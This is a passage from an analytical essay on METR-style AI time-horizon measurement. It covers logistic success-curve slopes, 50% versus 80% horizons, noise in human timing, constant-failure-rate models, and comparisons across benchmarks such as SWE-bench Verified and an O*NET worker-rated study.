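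The formula treats every loss as work to be redone from scratch, which is too harsh because many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable. It also ignores the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, which makes it too generous. Even with a win rate of 100%, reviewing would take 109 minutes, so the speedup is limited to about 3.6 times as long as a person has to check the work.

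## What makes success fall quickly or slowly as tasks get longer

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, about twice GPT-5's 137 minutes. But their 80% horizons were almost the same, at 27 and 25 minutes, because Opus 4.5's fitted curve is flatter. A flat curve can mean that an agent fails unpredictably even on fairly short tasks. It can also mean that the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of how hard it is for the agent.

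### From two horizons to a slope

With h for the 50% horizon and t for human time, METR's success curve is:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

The slope β is the drop in log-odds each time t doubles. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the value of t at which β(log₂h − log₂t) equals ln 4, or 1.386. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h · 2^(−ln 4/β)

The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope, and a published pair of horizons is enough to recover it:

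β = ln 4/log₂(50% horizon/80% horizon)

GPT-5's horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, or 2.45 doublings, so its slope is about 0.56. Those of Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, which gives about 0.41. For any other success rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)) takes the place of ln 4:

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.8 hours | 32 hours |
| 50% | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
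| 80% | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 7 seconds |

The fitted curves for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 cross at about 21 minutes, where both agents succeed 82% of the time. On shorter tasks, the curves put Opus 4.5, the newer model, behind. If the curves are taken literally, Opus 4.5 can attempt much longer tasks than GPT-5 but is no better for work that has to be right nine times out of ten.

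That conclusion depends heavily on the slope. If Opus 4.5's slope were 0.51 instead of 0.41, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes with the same 50% horizon. The 50% horizon is also uncertain, as METR could not say whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

### Why imperfect human times flatten the curve

An agent's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer when human time is a less accurate measure of difficulty. Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, and that human time matches difficulty perfectly. It succeeds on 88% of 15-minute tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. Now suppose that half the tasks of every length are four times as hard as their length suggests, and the other half are four times as easy. Half of the 15-minute tasks are now as hard as one-hour tasks were before, and the same agent succeeds on 50% of them. The other half are as easy as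 tasks of just under four minutes were, and it succeeds on 98% of them. Its average on 15-minute tasks therefore falls to 74%. By the same arithmetic, its success rate rises to 26% on four-hour tasks and stays at 50% on one-hour tasks, so the curve is much flatter.

A more realistic version lets the mismatch vary continuously. Let a task's difficulty, in doublings, be log₂t plus an error that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The height of the success curve at t is then the average of P over all these errors. This average has no exact formula, but the logistic function is close to Φ, the cumulative normal curve:

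1/(1 + exp(−x)) ≈ Φ(x√(π/8))

The factor √(π/8) makes the two equally steep at the midpoint. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The scatter in difficulty adds a second, independent normal variable, with variance πβ²s²/8, and variances add. The average is therefore another cumulative normal curve, stretched by the square root of the total variance. Converting it back to a logistic curve gives:

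observed slope ≈ β/√(1 + πβ²s²/8)

With β = 1 and s = 2 doublings, the observed slope is 1/√2.57, or 0.62. The 50% horizon stays the same because tasks are as likely to be harder than their length suggests as they are to be easier. But for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 80% horizon falls from 23 minutes to 13.

Scatter also limits how steep a curve can be. As β grows, the observed slope approaches 1.6/s, so with two doublings of scatter, even an agent that never varied from run to run would have a slope of only 0.8. The scatter would have to be 2.8 doublings (a typical mismatch of a factor of seven) to give such an agent GPT-5's slope of 0.56, and 3.9 doublings (a factor of 15) to give it Opus 4.5's slope of 0.41.

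Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of an agent on the same METR task all succeed or all fail 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Differences between tasks of the same length therefore explain much of why success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

Which curve to use for an 80% horizon depends on what the user knows about the job. Someone who knows only how long it takes people needs the flat curve, which averages over all tasks, because the job may be one of the hard ones. Someone who can recognise the jobs that suit an agent can rely on the agent for longer tasks than the flat curve suggests. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calls the flat curve "marginal" and the curve for a task of ordinary difficulty "typical". The gap between the two accounts for the roughly tenfold error that his analysis found in METR's 80%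 horizons.

### Where the scatter comes from

Some of it is timing error. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR estimated that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The standard deviations are therefore about 1.1 and 1.5 doublings, and averaging two people's times lowers the first to 0.8. By the formula above, an error of 0.8 doublings lowers a slope of 1 to 0.89, and an error of 1.5 lowers it to 0.73.

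Errors in the human times can also make success appear to fall more slowly as tasks get longer, because they spread the recorded times more widely than the true ones. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, so METR expects these errors to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, it added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed and extended the trend back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction raised the implied slope from 0.41 to 0.53, though METR stresses that the result is very uncertain.

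The correction assumes that recorded times scatter around true ones. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the correction is too large if true times instead scatter around recorded ones. That could happen when many different tasks share one recorded time, as METR's RE-Bench tasks do at eight hours. How horizons respond to added noise doesn't show which kind of error is present.

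Uneven skills also flatten the curve, even with better timing. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a suite that mixed the two would have a very flat curve. Differences within software can be large too. Kwa and colleagues describe a job that involved adding simple comments to ten Python files in METR's own code. A maintainer did it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, but the agents failed every one of about 30 runs.

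Kwa and colleagues also scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or mistakes that an agent can't undo. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered success by about 8 percentage points. Longer tasks also tended to be messier. The formula assumes that the mismatch between difficulty and human time is unrelated to length. If longer tasks tend to have more extra difficulty, the curve becomes steeper, which works against the flattening.

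Success can also fall with length because longer tasks contain more separable pieces. If a task consists of equal pieces, each with the same independent chance of failure, and one failure ruins the whole, then doubling the number of pieces squares the probability of success. This always lowers the log-odds of success by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, and the drop grows as success becomes less likely.

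Letting the agent repair its mistakes makes its horizon much longer but barely changes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If a task has eight pieces and the agent has a 90% chance on each, it completes the whole task 43% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine failures in ten, its chance on each piece rises to 99% and it completes the task 92% of the time. Its log-odds of success still fall by at least 0.69 each time the task doubles in length.

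Success can fall more slowly than that if the parts of a task succeed or fail together. An agent that writes a script to convert one file can use it on forty, while a person converting them by hand would need forty times as long. Such a task is far easier for the agent than its length suggests. Another task of the same length may require forty separate decisions, and this difference adds to the variation in success among long tasks.

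How designers divide work into tasks also affects how quickly success falls with length. One issue in METR's code contained two unrelated jobs, which took a maintainer 5 minutes and 235 minutes. METR split them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in all five runs on the short job and none on the long one. If METR had kept the issue as a single four-hour task, the model would have failed it.

Broken graders flatten the curve by producing failures on tasks that the agent can do. The fitting method amplifies this effect because it penalises a curve for each result by minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave that result. A failure on a task where the curve gives a 50% chance of success adds a penalty of 0.69, but a failure where it gives 99.9% adds 6.9, ten times as much. A few unexpected failures on very short tasks can therefore make the whole curve shallower.

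METR tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, which raised the implied slope from 0.41 to at least 0.64. Some of the original failures may have been careless mistakes by the agent rather than grading errors, but both affect the fit in the same way.

The defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified would make the problem worse. If they were spread evenly over all lengths, an agent that solved only the sound tasks would have the same success rate, 84% or lower, at every length, and an 80% horizon would depend more on the graders than on the agent.

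If a grader accepts wrong answers, or an agent can pass by guessing, success stays above zero on tasks the agent can't do. This flattens the curve at the long-task end. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds a term for lucky guesses when it fits curves to multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Too narrow a range of lengths

A benchmark needs tasks of very different lengths to measure a slope at all. Writing x for log₂t and x̄ for its average, the standard error of the slope is roughly:

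1/√(sum over tasks of P(1 − P)(x − x̄)²)

Suppose the true slope is 0.5 and a benchmark has 50 unrelated tasks, each run once, with lengths spread evenly around the agent's horizon. If the lengths span eight doublings, say from 15 minutes to 64 hours, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.16. If they span only two doublings, from two hours to eight, the standard error is about 0.50, so the estimate could easily come out at zero or 1.

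Task lengths in METR's suite span nearly 17 doublings. Over that range, Kwa and colleagues found that the time humans need for a task accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in models' average success. Over a range of only two doublings, the scatter described above can easily hide the effect of length.

The other benchmarks cover a much narrower range of task lengths. The middle half of GDPval's tasks span exactly two doublings, and nine-tenths of SWE-bench Verified's tasks fall into two time bands. When METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in 2025, many of the horizons lay outside the range of task lengths in the data. Those horizons depend on the slope and on the assumption that the log-odds of success follow the same straight line outside that range.

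### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve with no slope to estimate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however much of the task it has already done. The chance of getting through the whole task then shrinks by the same proportion each minute, as the amount of a radioactive material does:

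P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing two in a row. This is why an agent with an eight-hour horizon doesn't also have a 16-hour one.

Setting P to 80% gives t = h · ln 0.8/ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons of 15 and 59 minutes give a ratio of 0.25, and judged the difference to be within the noise. The later pairs fit less well:

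| Model | 80% horizon from Ord's formula | 80% horizon METR reported | Reported ratio to the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

GPT-5's result doesn't rule out the formula, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. The gap for Opus 4.5 is much larger. The reported horizons also come from fitted logistic curves, and failures on short tasks can flatten these curves, so the fit may account for part of each gap.

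Ord noticed that people don't fit the formula either. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of around 12 hours. A constant rate of failure would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that comes from halving the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out. It adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

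P = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

λ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the agent gets further into the task if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result and concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve alone, because failure rates can differ between tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. It succeeds on 25% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 2.5% if its half-life were 90 minutes on every task. The average failure rate appears to fall as tasks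 get longer only because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half.

Zhao proves more generally that a logistic success curve is compatible with a constant failure rate within each task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both meet this condition, so their horizons are evidence against a single half-life for the whole suite, but not against a separate half-life for each task.

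Repeated runs can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. The curve for two successes out of two should therefore be the ordinary success curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length, even if the rates differ between tasks. The shift would be larger if the failure rate fell during the task and smaller if it rose.

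For the five strongest models in METR's original data, Zhao estimates shifts of 0.24 to 0.45 doublings, with every 95% interval below one. This is the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord inferred, but not strong evidence that failure rates rise. The method assumes the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and on version 1.1 the result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. A small shift could also mean a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than its human time.

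Dividing a long job into parts and checking each one should help a great deal if failures build up minute by minute, but if an agent fails because the job contains one thing it can't do, it won't help with that part. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving agents progressively longer versions of the same task, which METR's data don't include.

### How much METR's modelling choices matter

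METR's March 2026 note arose from a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Until 3 March, METR subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of how well a curve fits. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates from small samples. This one pulled every slope towards zero, so the published curves were slightly too flat. The pairs for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from before the correction.

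A slope that is too flat also changes the 50% horizon when most of the tasks are much shorter or longer than that horizon. A flatter curve makes a strong agent's horizon longer because it reaches 50% at a longer task length. It makes a weak agent's horizon shorter. For example, an agent that succeeds on 15% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 8 minutes if its slope is 0.6 and 5 minutes if it is 0.5. The penalty therefore lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened weak ones'. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6's falling from about 14.5 hours to 12.

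In the note, METR then tested whether each model should have its own slope. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and checked how well they predicted the missing results. A single slope shared by all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with a different test, in which the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. The models' true slopes may still differ, but with so few tasks, estimating a slope for each model adds more noise than information.

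The contrast between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 seems to be an example of that noise. In Zhao's analysis of version 1.1, which has more long tasks, both have a slope of about 0.55. Their 80% horizons would then be about 42 minutes for GPT-5 and 52 minutes for Opus 4.5, and their curves would no longer cross at any task length that matters. The apparent lack of progress in reliability on the original suite was probably an artefact of the fit.

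For Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at the time, the alternatives give these results (some of the horizons are calculated from percentage changes in METR's note):

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model, METR's usual method | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.41 |
| One slope for all models | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 0.58 |
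| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | Over 2 hours | At least 0.64 |
| Corrected for timing noise | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 0.53 |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.45 |

Every alternative curve shortens the 50% horizon, and all but the last lengthen the 80% horizon. METR reports that reasonable alternative curves also lower the 50% horizon of other recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizon by up to 100%. The usual method therefore probably overstates the length of tasks the strongest agents can complete half the time, and understates the length of tasks they can complete fairly reliably. But the changes are small compared with the width of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

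METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40% (last row of the table), while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four tasks, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

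## How steep the curves have turned out to be in different domains

On METR's suite, a strong model's log-odds of success fall by about 0.55 with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. But that suite consists almost entirely of software work, and researchers have measured very different slopes in other domains. In some domains, human time hardly predicts success, so a time horizon means little there.

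### METR's study of nine other benchmarks

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks. The leading models' horizons differed more than 100-fold between benchmarks, and doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months.

METR often had only coarse data, such as a model's overall score and the rough lengths of the tasks. A horizon can still be estimated from such data by assuming a slope and finding the horizon at which the average predicted success rate matches the observed score. On SWE-bench Verified, the effect of the assumed slope depends on the score. If every task counts equally and the time bands are treated as 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes, a score of 50% implies a horizon of about 15 minutes with a slope of either 0.6 or 0.3. A score of 80% implies 1 hour 46 minutes with the steeper slope but seven and a half hours with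 the flatter one. Few of the tasks are that long, so the estimate at 80% depends mostly on the assumed slope.

The link between task length and failure also varied across benchmarks. It was strong on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. METR found almost no link on Video-MME, which asks questions about videos. This is perhaps because a question about an hour-long film may depend on a single scene, so it can take a person a long time without being harder for a model. Ord notes more generally that AI systems fail at some simple spatial puzzles but quickly do other jobs that would take people an extremely long time.

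A flat curve also makes doubling times hard to interpret. Suppose models' log-odds of success rise by g each year on tasks of every length, and the slope is β. The horizon then doubles every β/g years. If g is 1, a slope of 0.6 gives a doubling time of about seven months and a slope of 0.1 gives about five weeks, although the models improve equally fast. Some of METR's range of 2.5 to 17 months could therefore come from differences in slope rather than in how fast models improve.

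### The horizon on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues had already tried their method on SWE-bench Verified in the original time-horizon paper. They used the published results of six models, set each task's length to the geometric mean of its time band's limits, and treated tasks from the same code project as a family. The horizon doubled about every 70 days. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives the doubling time as under three months and presents it as support for exponential growth.

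The fairest comparison is with METR's 143-day doubling time for 2024 models, because it covers a period closer to the SWE-bench results than the longer seven-month trend does. That leaves a gap of about twofold to explain.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that their tasks' time labels are inaccurate. Their engineers took 33 minutes on short tasks labeled 3.9 minutes, but 132 minutes on longer tasks labeled 120. If the labels are too low only for short tasks, they make weak models' time horizons too short, which exaggerates growth.

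The measured times allow a rough test of this explanation. On a logarithmic scale, the two bands are 4.9 doublings apart according to the labels but only 2 doublings apart according to the engineers. Suppose the same compression, to about 40%, applies to every length. The middle band would then represent about 75 minutes, and the horizons would change as follows:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified, original labels | SWE-bench Verified, rescaled labels |
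|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 9 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 29 minutes | 17 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes | 93 minutes |

With the original labels, the weakest models' horizons are about an eighth as long as on METR's tasks, while o1's is longer than on METR's tasks. After rescaling, every model's horizon is two to four times as long as on METR's tasks. The doubling time becomes about 173 days, so errors in the labels could more than account for the gap.

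Four short tasks are very little evidence, however. Moving their average by one standard error in either direction gives a doubling time from about 125 to 280 days. That range includes METR's 143 days, so the explanation is plausible, but the data can't rule out other causes, such as models' exposure to the public answers.

The same rescaling makes the success curve about two and a half times as steep. A slope measured on SWE-bench Verified with the original labels is therefore likely to be too flat.

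### A flat stretch in METR's own suite

A single slope can also hide differences within one benchmark. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined together:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂t)

Each system has its own α, while all systems share β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. f can take any shape in which longer tasks don't become easier. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's with a single slope shared by all systems.

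Their second version also gives each task its own difficulty, as in item response theory. This difficulty is f(log₂t) plus two random deviations, one shared by the task's family and one specific to the task. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on a task to agree, so a sixth run adds much less information than the first. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, six runs would provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

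The function f is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a range that covers about four of the suite's nearly 17 doublings in task length. With one slope for all systems, METR's method gives a slope of about 0.58 per doubling. If the total fall is the same but almost none of it happens in the flat range, the slope elsewhere must be about 0.75 per doubling.

At a slope of 0.75 per doubling, the odds of success must rise about twelvefold to extend the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours, while extending it from 3 minutes to 30 takes very little improvement.

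Nguyen and Fithian checked that the spline was not just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results in each from a fit to the other four. Both versions of the spline beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, all the fits nearly coincide, so the flat stretch changes the history of the trend more than comparisons between current models.

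The second version estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than that version's own horizons do. The straight line in METR's plot seems to average over the whole suite and so recover ability well, even where it converts that ability into the wrong number of minutes.

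The present pattern may not hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a suite with tasks that take several days or weeks could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and that checking a straight-line fit would not reveal it.

### Thousands of tasks judged by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the flattest curves. Its title refers to two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, the success curve is steep, and each new model suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a certain length that earlier models nearly always failed. In a rising tide, the curve is flat, and success rises gradually on tasks of every length.

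They started from the O\*NET database and had GPT-4 select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each one into a specific assignment of about 150 words with all the necessary information. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words. The final data cover 6,648 O\*NET tasks and 12,078 assignments.

The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each first confirmed that the assignment was realistic, then rated five models' answers without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view the work. A score of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits, and Mertens and colleagues count this as success. Each judge also estimated how long the assignment would take a worker.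 There are 60,845 ratings in all.

Models succeeded 60% of the time. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling. The fitted curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% |
| 100 hours | 50% |

The average model in this study therefore has a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, but the same curve gives it an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. Neither number usefully describes what the models can do, because success depends so little on task length that a small change in the chosen success rate moves the horizon from seconds to weeks.

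Slopes differ between groups of occupations, but none comes near those on METR's suite:

| Job family | Success rate | Fall in log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 0.12 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.09 |
| Management | 56.0% | 0.08 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 0.04 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 0.02, not distinguishable from zero |
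| Legal | 49.8% | Slight rise, not distinguishable from zero |

Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of task length in half of the 22 job families. Legal work had the lowest success rate, but its rate didn't fall as tasks got longer, so a flat curve doesn't mean the work is easy. The curve for computer and mathematical work, the family closest to METR's subject matter, is nearly as flat as the rest, so the contrast with METR's results can't be explained simply by the difference between software and other work.

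How fast models appear to improve depends on the measure. On the tasks studied by Mertens and colleagues, the leading models' horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. But success on assignments of an hour and a half rose only from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.41 a year in log-odds. METR's doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, with a slope of 0.55 per doubling of task length, implies about 1.4 a year, more than three times as fast. The horizon doubled faster on Mertens and colleagues' tasks because the curve there is flatter, so the same gain in success lengthens the horizon more. They recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by success rates.

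### Why the workers' ratings give such a flat curve

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data with their own regression and found a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase, or 0.33 per doubling. This is four times the slope they found in their own data but lower than the 0.55 per doubling for a single strong model, as expected if the regression pools weak and strong models.

Very short tasks don't explain the difference. METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds and O\*NET doesn't, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data lowered the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase.

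The choice of models doesn't seem to explain the flat curves either. Many of the models are from the same period as those METR tested, and when Mertens and colleagues fitted each model separately, the curves were still flat with few exceptions. Larger models had somewhat steeper curves than smaller ones (0.32 against 0.23 per tenfold) because their advantage was greatest on short assignments. Models from 2025 had almost the same slope as earlier ones.

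Errors in the estimated times could explain more of the gap from METR's slope than Mertens and colleagues allow. In a simulation, they gave the tasks METR's slope and then added errors to the workers' times until the slope fell to 0.27. The typical error had to be a factor of 5.5, which they reasonably call implausible. But the simulation adds these errors to the reported times as if those were correct, when they already contain whatever errors the workers made.

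Allowing for this changes the slope considerably. The middle 80% of reported times run from half an hour to 25 hours, a standard deviation of about 2.2 doublings. METR puts the errors in its own experts' estimates at about 1.5 doublings. If the workers' errors were equally large and scattered around the true times, they would make up nearly half of the variance in the reported times and roughly halve the slope. The true slope would then be about 0.5 per tenfold increase, still only half of METR's. Errors could explain the whole difference only if the typical error were a factor of about 2.4 and the true times varied much less than the reported ones.

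The graders are harder to rule out as an explanation for the flat curve. The curve is just as flat when only work of at least average quality counts, and slightly flatter when only superior work does, so leniency alone doesn't explain it. Carelessness doesn't either, because ratings from people who passed all four attention checks produced the same slope as ratings from those who failed one. Mertens and colleagues excluded anyone who failed more than one.

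Random disagreement among graders would flatten the curve, but it would also shrink every other difference between success rates, including the improvement from year to year. The yearly improvement is a bit under a third as large as in METR's data, while the slope for the leading models is only about a sixth as steep. So if noise in the grading explains some of the flattening, something else must specifically weaken the effect of task length. Perhaps raters can check a short answer properly but have to judge the answer to a two-day assignment by whether it looks plausible. Nobody has tested this by comparing the ratings with a slower, more thorough review.

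The most likely explanation is how the tasks were prepared. A worker may need two days for a report because the facts are in different files and some colleagues are slow to reply. In this study, the prompt supplies the facts and the model writes a page or two of text. The estimated time is therefore for the job as done in a workplace, while the model does a version with much of the work removed. Mertens and colleagues correctly point out that the 700-word limit rarely mattered, since 84% of answers were under 600 words, but this also suggests that even the longest assignments could be answered briefly.

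The set-up also gives errors little chance to build up. The models gave one answer without opening files or running programs, whereas METR's agents may take hundreds of steps, any of which can go wrong. Mertens and colleagues propose that if the number of critical steps in a task of length T is proportional to T^γ, and the number of steps a model can complete before a fatal mistake varies with a spread of σ (on a logarithmic scale), then the slope is γ/σ. A small slope could mean that longer tasks contain few additional critical steps, or that models' performance is very erratic, and the ratings can't show which.

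On GDPval, which also covers many occupations but requires finished documents, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. So office work doesn't seem to produce a flat curve by itself, though the slopes can't be compared directly because GDPval measures success differently.

### People's success also falls with length

METR's human baseliners also fail more often on longer tasks, so they have their own success curve. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares this curve with those of AI systems. It argues that a fixed success rate of 50% or 80% is the wrong standard for human-level ability if people don't reach it themselves on long tasks.

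The comparison uses METR's fits on its original suite, with time in minutes:

| | α | Slope β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's baseliners | 2.55 | 0.39 | 98 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 0.58 | 137 minutes |

GPT-5 starts higher but falls faster. The two curves cross where their log-odds are equal:

log₂(crossing time) = (α of the model − α of the baseliners)/(β of the model − β of the baseliners)

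GPT-5 is more reliable than the human baseliners on tasks shorter than 269 minutes (calculated with unrounded values) and less reliable on longer ones. The post proposes this crossing time as a horizon relative to people. Up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, this horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon had doubled every seven months over the same period.

As a model's slope approaches the human one, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing time grows very large. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this number seriously, since both curves are practically at zero long before that point, but it concludes that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's baseliners and that fixed-reliability horizons understate progress.

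One commenter objected that the slopes show no steady trend. The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, which depends only on the slope, was 5.5 for GPT-4, 6.8 for o1, 4.4 for o3 and 5.2 for GPT-5. The post's author replied with a regression on OpenAI's models in which the flattening was barely statistically significant (p of about 0.04), but accepted that the trend was noisy. The commenter also suspected that Opus 4.5's curve was flat because the model did surprisingly poorly on short tasks.

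The flat curve was probably misleading, since Zhao estimates a slope of about 0.55 on version 1.1. With that slope and its original 50% horizon, Opus 4.5's curve would cross the baseliners' at around 70 hours instead of 444 billion minutes. That is still beyond the longest task in the suite, so the claim that Opus 4.5 matched these baseliners on METR's tasks holds, but not the claim that it had caught up at every length.

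The human curve is at least as doubtful. METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and Kwa and colleagues saw some people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities. If this happened mostly on long tasks, the human curve is steeper than it would be for people with a strong reason to finish. In the post's calculation, assuming that people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the fitted 22%, lowers the crossing for Opus 4.5 to 36 minutes, slightly less than the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

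The human curve also combines many people with different skills, each of whom attempted only some of the tasks, whereas a model's curve describes one system that attempted nearly all of them. Mixing strong and weak performers flattens a curve, as mixing easy and hard tasks does, so a human slope of 0.39 doesn't show that any individual's success falls that slowly. To measure one person's slope, METR would have to give the same engineer dozens of tasks that take from minutes to days, and pay enough to make the long ones worth finishing.

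## How well each benchmark separates frontier models

The slope of a success curve shows only how one model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. How well a benchmark separates models of similar ability depends on how fast its overall score rises with ability and how much of each score is due to chance. SWE-bench Verified has the most tasks of the four public test sets, and so the smallest sampling error, but it no longer separates its ten best entries.

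### From task curves to a score curve

If a benchmark has n tasks, and Pⱼ(θ) is the chance that a model of ability θ succeeds on task j, the model's expected score is the average of those chances:

S(θ) = (1/n) · Σ Pⱼ(θ)

On the invented benchmark Block, the chance of success rises at the same ability level for every task, so the score rises quickly around that level. The score rises more slowly on Ladder because only a few tasks' chances rise at any one level.

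Suppose every task has a discrimination of 1 and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The averaging works as it does for the scatter in difficulty that flattens success curves, so the same approximation applies. The score curve is nearly logistic, with a slope of 1/√(1 + πs²/8), and going from a score of 10% to 90% takes:

gain in ability ≈ 2 · ln 9 · √(1 + πs²/8)

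| Spread of difficulty, s | Ability needed to go from 10% to 90% | Points gained from one unit of ability around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 21 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 9 |

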